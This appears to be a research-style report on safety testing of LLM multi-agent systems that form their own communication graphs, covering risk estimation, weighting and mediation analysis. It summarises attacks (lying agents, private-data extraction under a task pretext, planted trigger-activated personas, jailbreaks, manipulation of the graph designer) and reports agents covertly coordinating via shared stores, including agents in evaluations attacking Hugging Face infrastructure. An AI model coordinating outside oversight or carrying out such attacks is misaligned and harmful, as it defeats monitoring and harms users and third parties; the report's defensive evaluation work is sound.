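# Evaluating the safety of AI agent systems that form their own communication networks

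## How a network of agents comes to design itself

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs that work on a task together by exchanging information. In much current research, each program runs on a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude. One program might plan a piece of software while another writes the code and a third looks for mistakes. In early systems, developers decided how many programs there would be and which could communicate with each other. Many developers now leave some or all of that decision to a search algorithm, a second model, or the programs that do the work. This makes the systems more flexible but harder to test for safety, because the group tested in the laboratory may have a different number of programs, or different connections between them, from the group that later handles a customer's request.

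### Agents, messages and graphs

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and usually tools, and that can send and receive messages. A *tool* is any function that lets the model act outside its own text, for instance by running code or querying a database. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary automation by whether the model picks the next step or a programmer has already fixed it. An agent's *role* is the part of its instructions that gives it a job, such as planner, coder or reviewer. A *message* is anything one agent produces that another takes as input.

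Agents and the channels between them form a *communication graph*, or *topology*. The agents are the nodes, and an edge from one agent to another means that the first can influence the second. *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes rounds in which each agent collects the messages of every agent with an edge pointing to it, adds them to its prompt and writes a new response.

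Five agents, A to E, can be connected in many ways. In a chain, A writes to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. This takes four one-way channels, and an error by A passes through three other agents before it reaches E, any of which might catch it or make it worse. In a star, A exchanges messages with each of the other four, which depend on A to relay anything they send one another. In a complete graph, every agent writes to every other. This takes 20 one-way channels, and one bad message can reach the whole group in a single round. Each channel can be open or closed, so even five agents allow 2<sup>20</sup> different graphs, a little over a million. The choice of graph affects even ordinary performance. Yang and colleagues report differences of up to 10% on standard benchmarks between topologies that use the same model.

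A network map that draws edges only where a developer has set up a message channel leaves out many of the ways agents influence one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues as places where one agent leaves something and another reacts to it. Some systems pass one model's internal numerical state directly into another model instead of using text, a method that *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) cites work in which agents aligned their numerical strategies over repeated interactions just by observing one another's choices.

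Agents can easily form a communication link that nobody specified, as Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) showed in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for saving intermediate results, which each agent's prompt described as its own scratch space. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one calculation, so neither could finish alone. No prompt mentioned other agents, so a graph drawn from the prompts would have had four nodes and no edges. When all four agents used the same store, both members of the pair submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. In a second version, which another researcher built from the written protocol, they did so in 47 of 50. With private stores and an otherwise identical interface, the figure was 0 of 50 in both versions.

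The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the researchers deleted the clause "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. These are toy tasks, and Abrahamsson and colleagues note that such a read shows that information passed between agents but does not establish that the agents intended to communicate. For a safety test, the passage of information matters, whatever the intention. In July 2026, agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI evaluations used a shared package cache as a message board, and many of them went on to attack the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

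### Four ways the graph becomes an output

In a system with a *fixed topology*, someone chooses the graph before the run and it doesn't change. *Agentic Hives* (2026) describes this as the common assumption of well-known frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT, in which the designer decides that there will be a planner, a coder and a reviewer, and hard-codes how they interact. Safety experiments often work the same way. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026), four agents exchange messages for at most four rounds over a random directed graph, but the researchers, not the agents, set the number of agents and the density of the edges.

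According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), once a system produces its own graph, the research question shifts from how agents perform within a given structure to which structure emerges from their interactions. The *topology generator* is whatever produces the graph. It may be an algorithm, a trained network, an agent that directs the others, or the agents' combined choices.

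Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, define three terms that help tell these cases apart. A *template* is the reusable design, a *realised graph* is the structure that a single run uses, and a *trace* is the record of that run, including its tool calls, failures and costs. Every run has a realised graph, even in a fixed system, but systems differ in how much of that graph the template determines in advance.

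For example, an employee of an online shop files a ticket asking for a repair because the checkout page rejects valid discount codes. With a fixed topology, the ticket goes to the planner, then the coder, then the reviewer, as every ticket does.

Now suppose that the developer let a search algorithm choose the workflow. Before deployment, the algorithm tried many candidate workflows on the developer's sample of old tickets, scored the results by the developer's rule and kept the best one. AFlow, for example, uses a tree search that weighs task scores against cost in dollars. Say the chosen workflow has a planner that feeds two coders, a tester that compares their patches, and a reviewer. The discount ticket and every later ticket go through this same workflow until the developer searches again, so a safety tester has one finished structure to examine. The workflow may contain branches, such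 as "if the tests fail, return the patch to the coder once". Yue and colleagues still count it as static because the branches were there before the ticket arrived.

A system that generates a graph for each task offers no such object. *Reward-Guided Autoregressive Graph Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Communication Topology Design* (Suwannapichat, Changaival and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. A trained network takes the request as input and selects a role for the first agent from a list. It then adds agents one at a time, selecting which earlier agents will send messages to each new one, until it produces a stop signal. (G-Designer, an earlier method, instead starts from a template graph and adapts it to the task.) For the discount ticket, the network might produce a coder and a tester with one edge between them. For the next ticket, which concerns stored card numbers, it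 might produce six agents. It generates each graph after the ticket arrives and before work on it begins. The trained network, the list of roles and the maximum number of agents stay the same from one ticket to the next. Some systems also redraw the graph every round, and Yang and colleagues represent these as a sequence of graph snapshots, one for each moment.

It's worth looking at what the generator learns to prefer. Suwannapichat and colleagues give a weight of 0.6 to a correct answer, 0.3 to using few agents and 0.1 to using few edges. On that reward, a reviewer whose only use is to stop dangerous patches costs something and earns nothing, unless it also happens to make answers correct more often. This isn't a quirk of one method. Yue and colleagues write the general aim of the field as task quality minus a weighted cost, averaged over tasks, graphs and runs:

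E[*R* − *λC*]

Here *R* is the quality score, *C* is the cost, and *λ* is the weight the designer puts on saving money or time. Harm is considered only if the designer includes it in the score or adds it as a constraint.

With *recruitment* the graph changes while the agents are working, and agents inside the graph change it. *When Child Inherits* (2026) gives the simplest formal version. If agent *a* creates agent *b*, the set of agents *A* and the set of edges *E* each grow by one element:

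*A* ← *A* ∪ {*b*},  *E* ← *E* ∪ {(*a*, *b*)}

The new agent also receives a role, a set of capabilities, some form of memory and a lifespan. In the shop, the coder might find that the discount codes fail because of a damaged database table, create an unplanned database specialist to deal with it, and pass on its notes. Developers usually limit this process. In *EffGen* (2026), a parent agent creates sub-agents only when the task's complexity score passes a threshold, and it must do the work itself once it reaches a maximum depth.

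Agents can also divide up the jobs among themselves without changing the network's membership. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compares several rules for this. Under Coordinator, a single agent assigns all the roles, which makes it an *orchestrator*. Under Sequential, agents act in a fixed order, and each reads what its predecessors have finished before picking a role or sitting the task out. Under Broadcast, all agents announce the role they intend to take and then make a final choice. Under Shared, all agents choose at once, using only a history of roles from earlier tasks. The amount of self-organisation varies a lot between these rules, but a human wrote each one. In the shop, the tester might read the coder's patch, see that it needs a security check more than another test, and make itself the security reviewer, while the underlying models and the rule for taking turns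 stay the same.

So far, the shop has run all of its agents. Wibowo and Polyzos call such a system closed because it has one point of control. An *open network* is one that agents run by different parties may join and leave. According to *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026), the owner of a single application controls the model, the prompt, the tools and the permissions, and knows which components to trust, but an open network removes that assurance. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) divides cooperation in an open network into two stages, in which agents first look for suitable partners and then connect and negotiate over the specific task.

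If the shop has no database specialist, its planner can look for one elsewhere. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how this works under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. The planner reads an outside agent's *Agent Card*, a file that describes the agent's identity, skills and address, and can then delegate the repair without seeing that agent's model, memory or tools. The outside agent may pass part of the work to other agents, which don't appear in the shop's own record of the graph. Members also come and go, at a rate that engineers call *churn*. *Usable Agent Discovery for Decentralized AI Systems* (Dazzi, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes churn caused by host machines failing or leaving from churn caused by agents on healthy machines switching on and off with demand. The participants can change the network at any time, and the main thing they can rely on to stay fixed is the format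 of their messages.

Nothing stops a developer from combining these. A searched workflow can contain an orchestrator that recruits helpers from an open network.

### Changes of members, tasks and configuration

Other parts of an agent system besides its communication graph can change during testing. Research on open agent systems, which is older than language-model agents, separates three kinds of change. *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a forest fire. *Agent openness* means that the membership changes, as when firefighters leave because they have run out of suppressant. *Task openness* means that the jobs change, as when fires start, spread and burn out. *Frame openness* means that an agent's own goals, preferences or capabilities change while it remains a member. The agents in *PLATO* learn by trial and error and don't use language models, but the distinctions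 apply easily to agents that do.

In the shop, agent openness occurs when an outside database agent goes offline halfway through the repair. Task openness occurs when a second ticket, about failed refunds, arrives while the first is still open. Frame openness would occur if the vendor replaced the model behind its agent, or if the coder's memory filled up with notes from past repairs.

Monitoring only the graph can miss frame openness, because agents may start to respond differently to the same message while the nodes, the edges and the log of who wrote to whom look the same. Frame openness affects even a searched workflow whose graph never changes, because a model update or a new prompt can alter the behaviour of a structure that passed its test. Saleh Abadi and colleagues set it aside for future work.

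### What a safety test counts

Tests of these systems often report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which a specified harmful outcome occurs, and the *refusal rate*, the share of harmful requests that the system declines.

The refusal rate and the attack success rate don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent can accept a harmful request and then fail to carry it out, or refuse and do harm in the same run. Agent Security Bench, a widely used set of tests, records a success whenever a harmful tool runs. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that between 5% and 28% of these successes also include a refusal. In a network, this could happen when a reviewer agent declines to approve a command that a coder agent has already run.

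The denominators also differ. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports refusals on one benchmark as a share of all harmful requests, and successful attacks on another as a share of only the outputs that a program could parse. Some testers try each request once, while others try it many times and count it as a success if any attempt works. An attack that works 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found a similar effect with unaltered harmful requests, whose reported success rate was low for a single response and much higher over 100 repetitions.

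When a system has several agents, the tester also has to choose whether to calculate the attack success rate by run or by agent. If one agent out of five carries out a harmful command in each of ten runs, the rate is 100% by run and 20% by agent. Both figures are correct, but readers can't interpret either one unless the tester states the unit.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, which depends on which attacks the tester samples, what counts as success and the test conditions. Comparing two rates that differ in these respects is like comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. They were writing about attacks on single systems, but a communication graph is plainly one of the conditions. A tester can copy a graph that the developer has fixed,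 but if the system forms its own, the tester is holding constant a graph that will change in use.

There is good reason to think that a model's surroundings affect its safety. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave language models 50 harmful chemistry requests, first alone and then inside the software that turns a model into a scientific agent. They tried each request three times and counted it as harmfully answered if any of the three answers was harmful. GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful help on 2% of the requests. The same model reached 20% inside one agent system, 24% inside another and 72% inside DrugAgent, which is itself a multi-agent system, while a fourth system left the rate at 2%. Lee and colleagues don't yet know which parts of the software are responsible, and in some of their other tests the software lowered the rate, so no correction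 factor would turn the model's score into the agent's score. A network that forms itself may surround each model with different agents for every ticket, so it is unclear how much a safety test of one graph can show about a system that will go on to form others.

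## What must be estimated when the network is an output

How much a test of one graph is worth depends on how often the system forms that graph, and for which tasks. Let *x* stand for a task, such as a ticket in the online shop, and *G* for a communication graph. Write *p*(*G* | *x*) for the probability that the system forms graph *G* when it receives task *x*, and *r*(*G*, *x*) for the probability that a run on task *x* with graph *G* ends in a specified harmful outcome. *Deployment risk* is the probability of harm averaged over the tasks and graphs that the running system actually produces:

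Deployment risk = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *q*(*x*) Σ<sub>*G*</sub> *p*(*G* | *x*) *r*(*G*, *x*)

Here *q*(*x*) is the share of task *x* in the system's workload. For each task, the inner sum weights each graph's harm probability by the chance that the system forms that graph. The outer sum averages the results over the workload.

With a fixed topology, one graph has probability 1 and the inner sum reduces to *r*(*G*, *x*) for that graph. The same is true of a single workflow that a search method such as AFlow chose before deployment. Running that graph on representative tasks therefore measures deployment risk directly. If the system forms its own graphs, the same test measures *r* only for the few graphs the tester picked and gives no information about *p*. Most existing tests have this limit, since *SoK*, a review of multi-agent security research (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found that 42 of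 44 evaluations fixed the system's membership before the run.

Which graph is safest can depend on the task, so a tester may not be able to rank graphs once and reuse the ranking. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements of the same model. On one set of harmful tasks, a mesh, in which each agent handles the whole task and sees its goal, had the lowest rate of completed harm of any multi-agent arrangement, and its rate was below the single agent's 10.0%. On another set, OS-Harm, the rate was 13.6% for the mesh, 9.1% for a star and 4.5% for the single agent.

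### When the system picks graphs by task

The following figures are hypothetical. Half of the shop's tickets are easy and half are hard. The system can form a sparse graph, with few channels, or a dense one. On easy tickets the harm probability is 2% with the sparse graph and 1% with the dense graph. On hard tickets it is 20% with the sparse graph and 15% with the dense graph. The generator chooses the sparse graph for 90% of easy tickets and the dense graph for 90% of hard ones. Over 2,000 tickets, the expected results are:

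| Ticket | Graph | Runs | Harm probability | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Sparse | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Easy | Dense | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Hard | Sparse | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Hard | Dense | 900 | 15% | 135 |

Deployment risk is 174 harmful runs out of 2,000, or 8.7%. In the logs, the sparse graph has 38 harmful runs out of 1,000 (3.8%) and the dense graph has 136 out of 1,000 (13.6%). The dense graph is safer on both easy and hard tickets, but it looks more than three times as dangerous because the generator uses it mostly for hard ones. A developer who made this *selection* error and allowed only sparse graphs would raise the risk from 8.7% to 11%, the average of the sparse graph's rates on easy tickets (2%) and hard tickets (20%). Allowing only dense graphs would lower it to 8%.

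If a tester instead avoids the logs and tries both graphs on a representative sample of tickets, the harm rates are 11% for sparse and 8% for dense, which correctly ranks the dense graph as safer. But if the tester then averages the two, the estimated deployment risk is 9.5%, which is too high. This error of *wrong weights* is easy to make here because the generator uses each graph in half of its runs. The tester's equal weights are wrong because the generator uses the two graphs on different tickets. On hard tickets it picks the dense graph nine times out of ten, so the harm rate is 15.5%, while equal weights imply 17.5%. If the generator preferred sparse graphs for hard tickets, the same 9.5% would be too low.

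The logs can still give the right comparison if the tester knows how likely the generator was to choose each graph for each kind of ticket. The 18 harmful runs with sparse graphs on easy tickets come from nine-tenths of the easy tickets, so using sparse graphs on every easy ticket would have produced about 18/0.9 = 20. The 20 harmful runs with sparse graphs on hard tickets come from one-tenth of the hard tickets, so using sparse graphs on every hard ticket would have produced about 20/0.1 = 200. The total is 220 harmful runs out of 2,000, or 11%, which matches the result of using sparse graphs on every ticket. For dense graphs, the same calculation gives 1/0.1 + 135/0.9 = 160 harmful runs, or 8%.

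Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. Liu (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data with Confounded Social Links*, extends a version of it to networks that people form for themselves. His example is a text-message service for contacting local officials in 16 Ugandan villages, which 135 of 3,018 respondents had adopted. He wanted to know how the service affected political participation, including through friends who used it. But villagers with formal leadership roles have nearly twice as many social ties as other residents, and these roles may also affect political participation. Comparing residents who have many adopter friends with residents who have none would therefore mix the effect of those friends with the effect of leadership.

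Liu's method requires the researcher to have recorded the characteristics that shape both the ties and the outcome. For an agent system, this means recording whatever affects the generator's choice of graph. If the generator receives the full text of a ticket but the tester's log contains only the label "hard", the generator may still be sending the hardest of those tickets to the dense graph, and weighting by the label won't correct for that. Developers have an advantage over researchers who study villages, because they can store the generator's exact input and, for many generators, the probability it gave to each choice. But weighting can't help if the generator used the dense graph for every hard ticket. The logs would then contain no hard ticket with a sparse graph, and someone would have to run that combination on purpose.

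### Graphs that nobody has tested

Four agents have 12 one-way channels between them, so they can form 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, directed graphs, which is few enough to test every one. Ten agents have 90 channels and can form 2<sup>90</sup> graphs, about 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Treating the agents as interchangeable would divide that number by at most 3.6 million, leaving more than 10<sup>20</sup>. Agents with different roles and access also aren't interchangeable, such as a coder with access to the customer database and a reviewer without it.

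These numbers matter less than they seem to if the tester only wants the average. The tester can sample tickets from the real workload, let the system form whatever graphs it likes, and count the harmful runs, which estimates deployment risk without listing any graphs at all. Suppose that 300 independent runs cause no harm. The 95% upper confidence bound is the harm rate at which 300 harmless runs in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

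(1 − *r*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 1%

The bound is the same whether the generator can form two graphs or 2<sup>90</sup>.

It is far weaker for any one kind of graph. Suppose that 1% of runs use a graph in which an outside agent can write to the customer database. This type of graph will appear about three times in 300 runs, and if all three runs are harmless, the calculation becomes:

(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 63%

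So the test can't rule out that this type of graph causes harm in more than half of the runs where it appears. The type also has about a 5% chance of not appearing in the sample at all. As long as it appears in only 1% of runs, it can add at most one percentage point to deployment risk. If it becomes common, the 300 runs will be almost useless for estimating the risk it adds.

The same reasoning limits what a tester can conclude from a chosen set of graphs. If the tested graphs account for 95% of runs and cause harm in 1% of those, the remaining 5% could be harmless or always harmful, and deployment risk could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%. (A mathematical guarantee for a whole class of graphs would narrow this range, provided the generator stays inside the class.)

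A tester who runs the rare graph deliberately needs 299 harmless runs to bring the upper bound on its harm rate down to 1%. Waiting for the system to form the graph that many times would take about 30,000 runs. The tester should use tickets for which the generator would choose that graph, since its harm rate on other tickets may be quite different.

### When the generator changes

An estimate of deployment risk goes out of date when *p* shifts, even if no graph has become more dangerous. Suppose the shop's developer puts more weight on cost, and the generator starts to choose the sparse graph for 90% of hard tickets. With the harm probabilities in the table unchanged, the harm rate on hard tickets rises from 15.5% to 19.5%, and deployment risk rises from 8.7% to 10.7%.

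Such a shift can happen without any change to the generator's code. In *CARD* (2026), a method for designing agent topologies, the graph depends on the task, the underlying model and the available resources, so a model upgrade or a missing data source can change which agents communicate. An attacker can also cause a shift. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that attackers could manipulate the agent that designs the network into connecting a public chatbot to a sensitive database. A check of the design before deployment would miss a graph created for a single task. Such manipulation could make a graph that appeared in 1% of harmless test runs the usual graph for an attacker's requests.

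If only the generator has changed, the tester can keep the old estimates of *r*, sample graphs from the new generator without running the agents, and calculate the new average. This won't work for graphs that the old generator never formed. It also won't work if the developer has replaced the model that runs the agents, because that changes *r*.

Research on human groups suggests that old estimates may not hold when groups are formed in a new way. New students at the United States Air Force Academy join squadrons of about 30 and mostly live and study with them. *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?* (Carrell, Sacerdote and West, 2013) used data from years of random assignment to estimate how classmates affect grades. Students with low predicted grades seemed to gain from having more squadron members with high verbal test scores. The researchers then designed squadrons to exploit this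 and randomly assigned half of two incoming classes to the new scheme. They predicted that the weakest third of students would gain 0.053 grade points, but those students scored 0.061 points lower than the control group (*p* = 0.055).

Carrell and colleagues checked whether the original estimates had been a fluke, and found that the estimated influence of classmates was about the same in the control group as in the earlier data. But in surveys, weak students in the designed squadrons were much more likely than those in the control group to study with other weak students. The researchers had chosen who was in each squadron, but students still chose their own friends within it. This problem had not appeared in the earlier data. There, weak students did better than average in squadrons that were unusually mixed by chance, on four of five measures of mixing.

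Software agents may not group themselves as students do, and the evidence about friendships comes from survey answers. But if agents can choose whom to consult, a developer relies on the same assumption when teaming weaker agents with stronger ones because weaker agents did better that way in past runs.

### The graph as a mediator

In the Air Force experiment, the intervention affected grades partly by changing who studied with whom. A variable through which an intervention has part of its effect is called a *mediator*. The communication graph can mediate the effect of any change a developer makes to an agent system, including safety measures.

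Suppose, again with hypothetical figures, that the shop's developer installs a filter that checks every message between agents and cuts the probability of harm by a tenth for every graph and every ticket. The filter also makes messages more expensive, so the generator switches to sparse graphs for 90% of hard tickets. If the system had kept its old graphs, the filter would have lowered deployment risk from 8.7% to 7.83%. With the new graphs, the risk would be 10.7% without the filter and is 9.63% with it, so deployment risk is higher than before the filter was installed, even though the filter makes every graph safer.

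Write *Y*(*a*, *G*(*b*)) for the average harm rate with the filter in state *a* and the graphs that the system would form with the filter in state *b*, where 1 means on and 0 means off. The total effect then splits into two parts:

*Y*(1, *G*(1)) − *Y*(0, *G*(0)) = [*Y*(1, *G*(0)) − *Y*(0, *G*(0))] + [*Y*(1, *G*(1)) − *Y*(1, *G*(0))]

The first bracketed difference is the *direct effect*, the change in harm with the old graphs kept in place, which is −0.87 percentage points. The second is the *indirect effect*, the part due to the change of graphs, which is +1.80 points. They sum to the total effect, +0.93 points.

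Gao (2024), in *Endogenous Interference in Randomized Experiments*, uses this decomposition for experiments in which a treatment changes a social network. One of her examples is a trial in 19 Nepalese villages that offered savings accounts to a random half of 915 households. Researchers recorded which households exchanged loans or gifts before and after the offer. The number of links hardly changed, from 328 to 329, but only 73 of the original links survived and 256 new ones formed. Some of this turnover would probably have happened anyway, since many links between households that received no offer also broke or formed. A developer who monitors only the number of channels in an agent network could similarly miss large changes in which agents are connected.

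The term in the equation that is hard to estimate is *Y*(1, *G*(0)), the harm rate with the filter on but with the graphs the system would have formed with it off. No ordinary run produces this combination. In studies of people, estimating it requires assuming how the outcome under one treatment relates to the network under the other. Gao points out that nobody can validate this assumption, because no experiment can measure both for the same person.

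A software tester can often give the system a ticket with the filter off, save the graph it forms, reset everything, and then run the same ticket through the saved graph with the filter on. This works best when the system completes its graph before the agents start work. The reset must include memories and shared files, and imposing the graph must not itself change how the agents behave. Resampling the model's outputs adds noise, so the tester should repeat the procedure many times.

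### Forced-graph and free-running tests

The experimenter imposes the graph in a *forced-graph test*, but only records the graph the system forms in a *free-running test*. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the underlying difference with a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. To find out whether the drug will help the population, given how people actually use aspirin, a researcher should let patients take aspirin as they choose and measure the drug's total effect. To advise patients about aspirin, the researcher should compare the drug with no drug twice, once with all patients taking a set dose of aspirin and once with none taking it.

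Pearl calls the effect at a set dose the *controlled* direct effect and the effect at each patient's usual dose the *natural* direct effect. One can be zero when the other is not. He imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. This patient's usual dose of aspirin without the drug is zero, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin is prescribed, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is not zero.

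A forced-graph test of the shop's filter measures a controlled direct effect. For example, on hard tickets with the dense graph, it would show harm falling from 15% to 13.5%. The same test on every other combination of graph and ticket would also show an improvement, so even a complete set of forced-graph tests would not reveal the rise in deployment risk. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the controlled direct effect can't capture an indirect effect. The tester would need to know how the filter changes *p*, and can learn that only from the generator.

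A free-running test, with the filter randomly on or off, would find the rise of 0.93 points. It would not show whether the filter or the generator's response to it was at fault, so the developer would not know whether to remove the filter or restrict the generator. The result would also apply only to that generator and that mix of tickets. A developer needs the free-running result to decide whether to release the system as it stands, but needs the forced-graph results to decide which graphs to forbid, because a ban is a way of forcing the graph.

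In a free-running test, the tester must also choose whether to report the harm rate for the graphs that appeared or estimate its average over the graphs that the generator could have formed. Liu treats the equivalent choice for social networks as a choice of what to estimate, and recommends averaging when the decision concerns villages whose ties nobody has yet observed. A decision to release an agent system is similar because it concerns future tickets and graphs.

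The label "free-running" needs care because an experimenter can let one part of a system vary freely and hold another fixed. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents claims, such as that someone had approved an expense, and recorded how often the system acted on false ones. The claims reached the deciding agent by different routes through other agents. When the researchers fixed the wording of the final message, none of 27 comparisons between routes showed a large effect, defined as at least ten percentage points with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

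In the next experiment, the agents along the route could rewrite the message. In one authorisation setting with 30 tasks, the rate of action on false claims was lower on one route than on another, by 33.3 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 16.7 points with Claude Sonnet 5. The rate was the same on both routes with Nemotron 3 Super, and 6.7 points higher on the first route with Llama 4 Maverick. With fixed messages, the differences on the same tasks were between 0 and 3.3 points.

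Zhu and colleagues treat the gap between the two experiments as descriptive, not as an identified mediation effect, so they don't claim that the route has its effect through rewriting. They call the second experiment free-running because the content of the messages was free, but they still imposed every route. Both experiments are therefore forced-graph tests in the terms used here. The results do show that a tester who fixes the messages along with the graph may find almost no effect of topology and miss a large one that depends on how agents change the messages they pass on.

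### Graphs that change during a run

So far, each run has had one graph. In *TodyComm* (2026), the system redraws its connections from round to round according to how the agents behave, and with recruitment the set of agents changes as well. The generator probability then needs a time index. Let *G*<sub>*t*</sub> be the graph in round *t* and *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> the history up to that point, which includes all earlier graphs, messages and actions. The system forms its next graph with probability

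*p*(*G*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*, *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

and the agents then produce new messages and actions, which become part of the history for the next round. Deployment risk is the total probability of the histories that contain harm, averaged over tasks. With four agents and five rounds there are 4,096<sup>5</sup> possible sequences of graphs, about 10<sup>18</sup>, before counting anything the agents might write.

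When agents form their own network, selection happens during the run, because they choose connections in response to earlier events. Suppose the coder recruits a security reviewer whenever a patch looks suspicious. Runs with a reviewer will contain more harm than runs without one, even if the reviewer prevents most of it. A tester can make the comparison fairer by including only runs with equally suspicious patches. But the first round's graph may have helped produce those patches, perhaps by cutting the coder off from the planner. The tester would then miss that part of the graph's effect. The tester therefore has to estimate the effect of each round's graph given the history before it, rather than put the whole sequence into a single comparison.

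Recruitment can also violate the assumptions behind some safety claims. According to a classical result, group decisions can tolerate malicious members only while they make up less than a third of the group. Two malicious agents out of seven are within that limit, but if each creates one malicious helper, four out of nine are malicious, which exceeds it. Yang, Xu and colleagues argue that any claim about the tolerable share of malicious agents is incomplete unless the system also defines who may join and how newly created agents inherit trust.

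A tester can force a whole sequence of graphs, but the graphs may not fit what happens in the new run. For example, the coder in a recorded run might have found a damaged table in round two and recruited a database specialist in round three. When the tester replays those graphs, the coder may not look at the table, and the specialist then arrives with nothing to do. Events in the replay no longer affect who is recruited, and in the real system that effect may be the source of the danger.

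A tester can avoid this by intervening at a single point. The tester saves the complete state of the system when the coder is about to recruit the specialist and makes two copies. The tester allows the recruitment in one copy, blocks it in the other, and lets both run freely to the end. Over many such pairs, the difference in harm is the effect of the recruitment, including any later changes it causes to the network. The method works only on systems that the tester can pause and copy, which rules out most open networks.

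## Experiments on fixed networks and how far their results carry

Most of what researchers know about how a network's shape affects safety comes from forced-graph tests. Four studies each compared several graphs under one kind of attack, and they disagree about which graph is the most dangerous. A developer who wants to steer a topology generator away from dangerous graphs needs to know why the results differ.

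### Four attacks on fixed networks

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NetSafe*, studied how one lying agent affects the others. They connected six GPT-4o-mini agents in five different graphs and told one agent to defend a wrong answer. Each agent first answered a question alone, then repeatedly read its neighbours' answers and reasons and answered again, giving ten answers in total. They measured harm as the loss of accuracy among the five normal agents. The first version of the paper appeared in October 2024, so its models are now old.

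On 153 simple factual statements, accuracy in what Yu and colleagues call a star graph fell from 95.03% to 66.80% when an attacker was present. This is a drop of 28.2 percentage points, which the abstract reports as 29.7% because it measures the drop relative to the starting accuracy. With no attacker, accuracy in the same graph fell from 93.57% to 92.92%, so discussion alone did little damage.

Other kinds of bad content hardly spread. When the task was to recognise stereotypes, the normal agents stayed above 99% accurate in every graph. In a complete graph of six GPT-3.5 Turbo agents, the researchers jailbroke five, using prompts to override their safety training. The sixth agent's toxicity score was 0.097, while the jailbroken agents averaged 0.920.

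Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, studied leaks of private information. One agent received an invented private document, such as an adoption certificate with a child's name and birth date, and the group discussed a harmless question about that type of document. Another agent had up to ten rounds to extract the private details, and presented its questions as necessary for the task. In pilot runs, agents told outright to steal the data often refused. The leak rate is the share of all private items that the attacker recovered. The researchers tested six families of graph with four to six agents, and varied the positions of the attacker and its target within each graph.

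In *MASTER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack in which no agent is malicious at the start. A user asks five agents to introduce themselves until their answers reveal every role and connection. The user then plants a malicious persona, which the agents pass on to one another, and sends a code phrase that activates it during an ordinary task. A language model judges whether each agent's output is harmful.

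In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, the user simply makes a harmful request. The researchers tested 13 arrangements of agents on 100 harmful browser tasks, 160 coding tasks and 44 desktop tasks, mainly with GPT-4o. They sorted each run into one of four outcomes: the system refused while planning, refused after an agent had delegated the work, took some harmful action without finishing the task, or completed it.

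| Attack | Unit counted | Worst graph | Safest graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent argues for wrong answers | Answers by normal agents | "Star" for facts and common sense, tree for maths | Chain for facts and common sense, complete for maths |
| One agent extracts another's private data | Private items | Complete and star-ring | Chain and tree |
| A user plants malicious personas | Agent outputs | "Hierarchy", then complete | Chain |
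| A user makes harmful requests | Tasks | Star for browser, chain for code and desktop | Mesh for browser, star for code and desktop |

### Why the worst graph differs

The first three rows agree more than their labels suggest, because the "star" in *NetSafe* isn't an ordinary star. In an ordinary star of six agents, the hub has a direct link to each of the other five, and the remaining ten pairs are two steps apart. Yu and colleagues report each graph's efficiency, which is the average of 1/distance over all 15 pairs. An ordinary star would score

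(5 × 1 + 10 × ½) / 15 ≈ 0.67

but they report 0.833, which requires ten direct links. The centrality they report for the attacker, 0.544, also fits a hub surrounded by a ring of five agents who talk to their neighbours. At the hub of an ordinary star it would be 0.707.

Liu and colleagues call this graph a star-ring, and found that it and the complete graph leaked the most. The "hierarchy" in *MASTER* is similar, since one agent is linked to all the others, which also talk to their neighbours. Across three studies with quite different attacks, a hub with extra links between its neighbours was the least safe or nearly so, and the chain was usually the safest.

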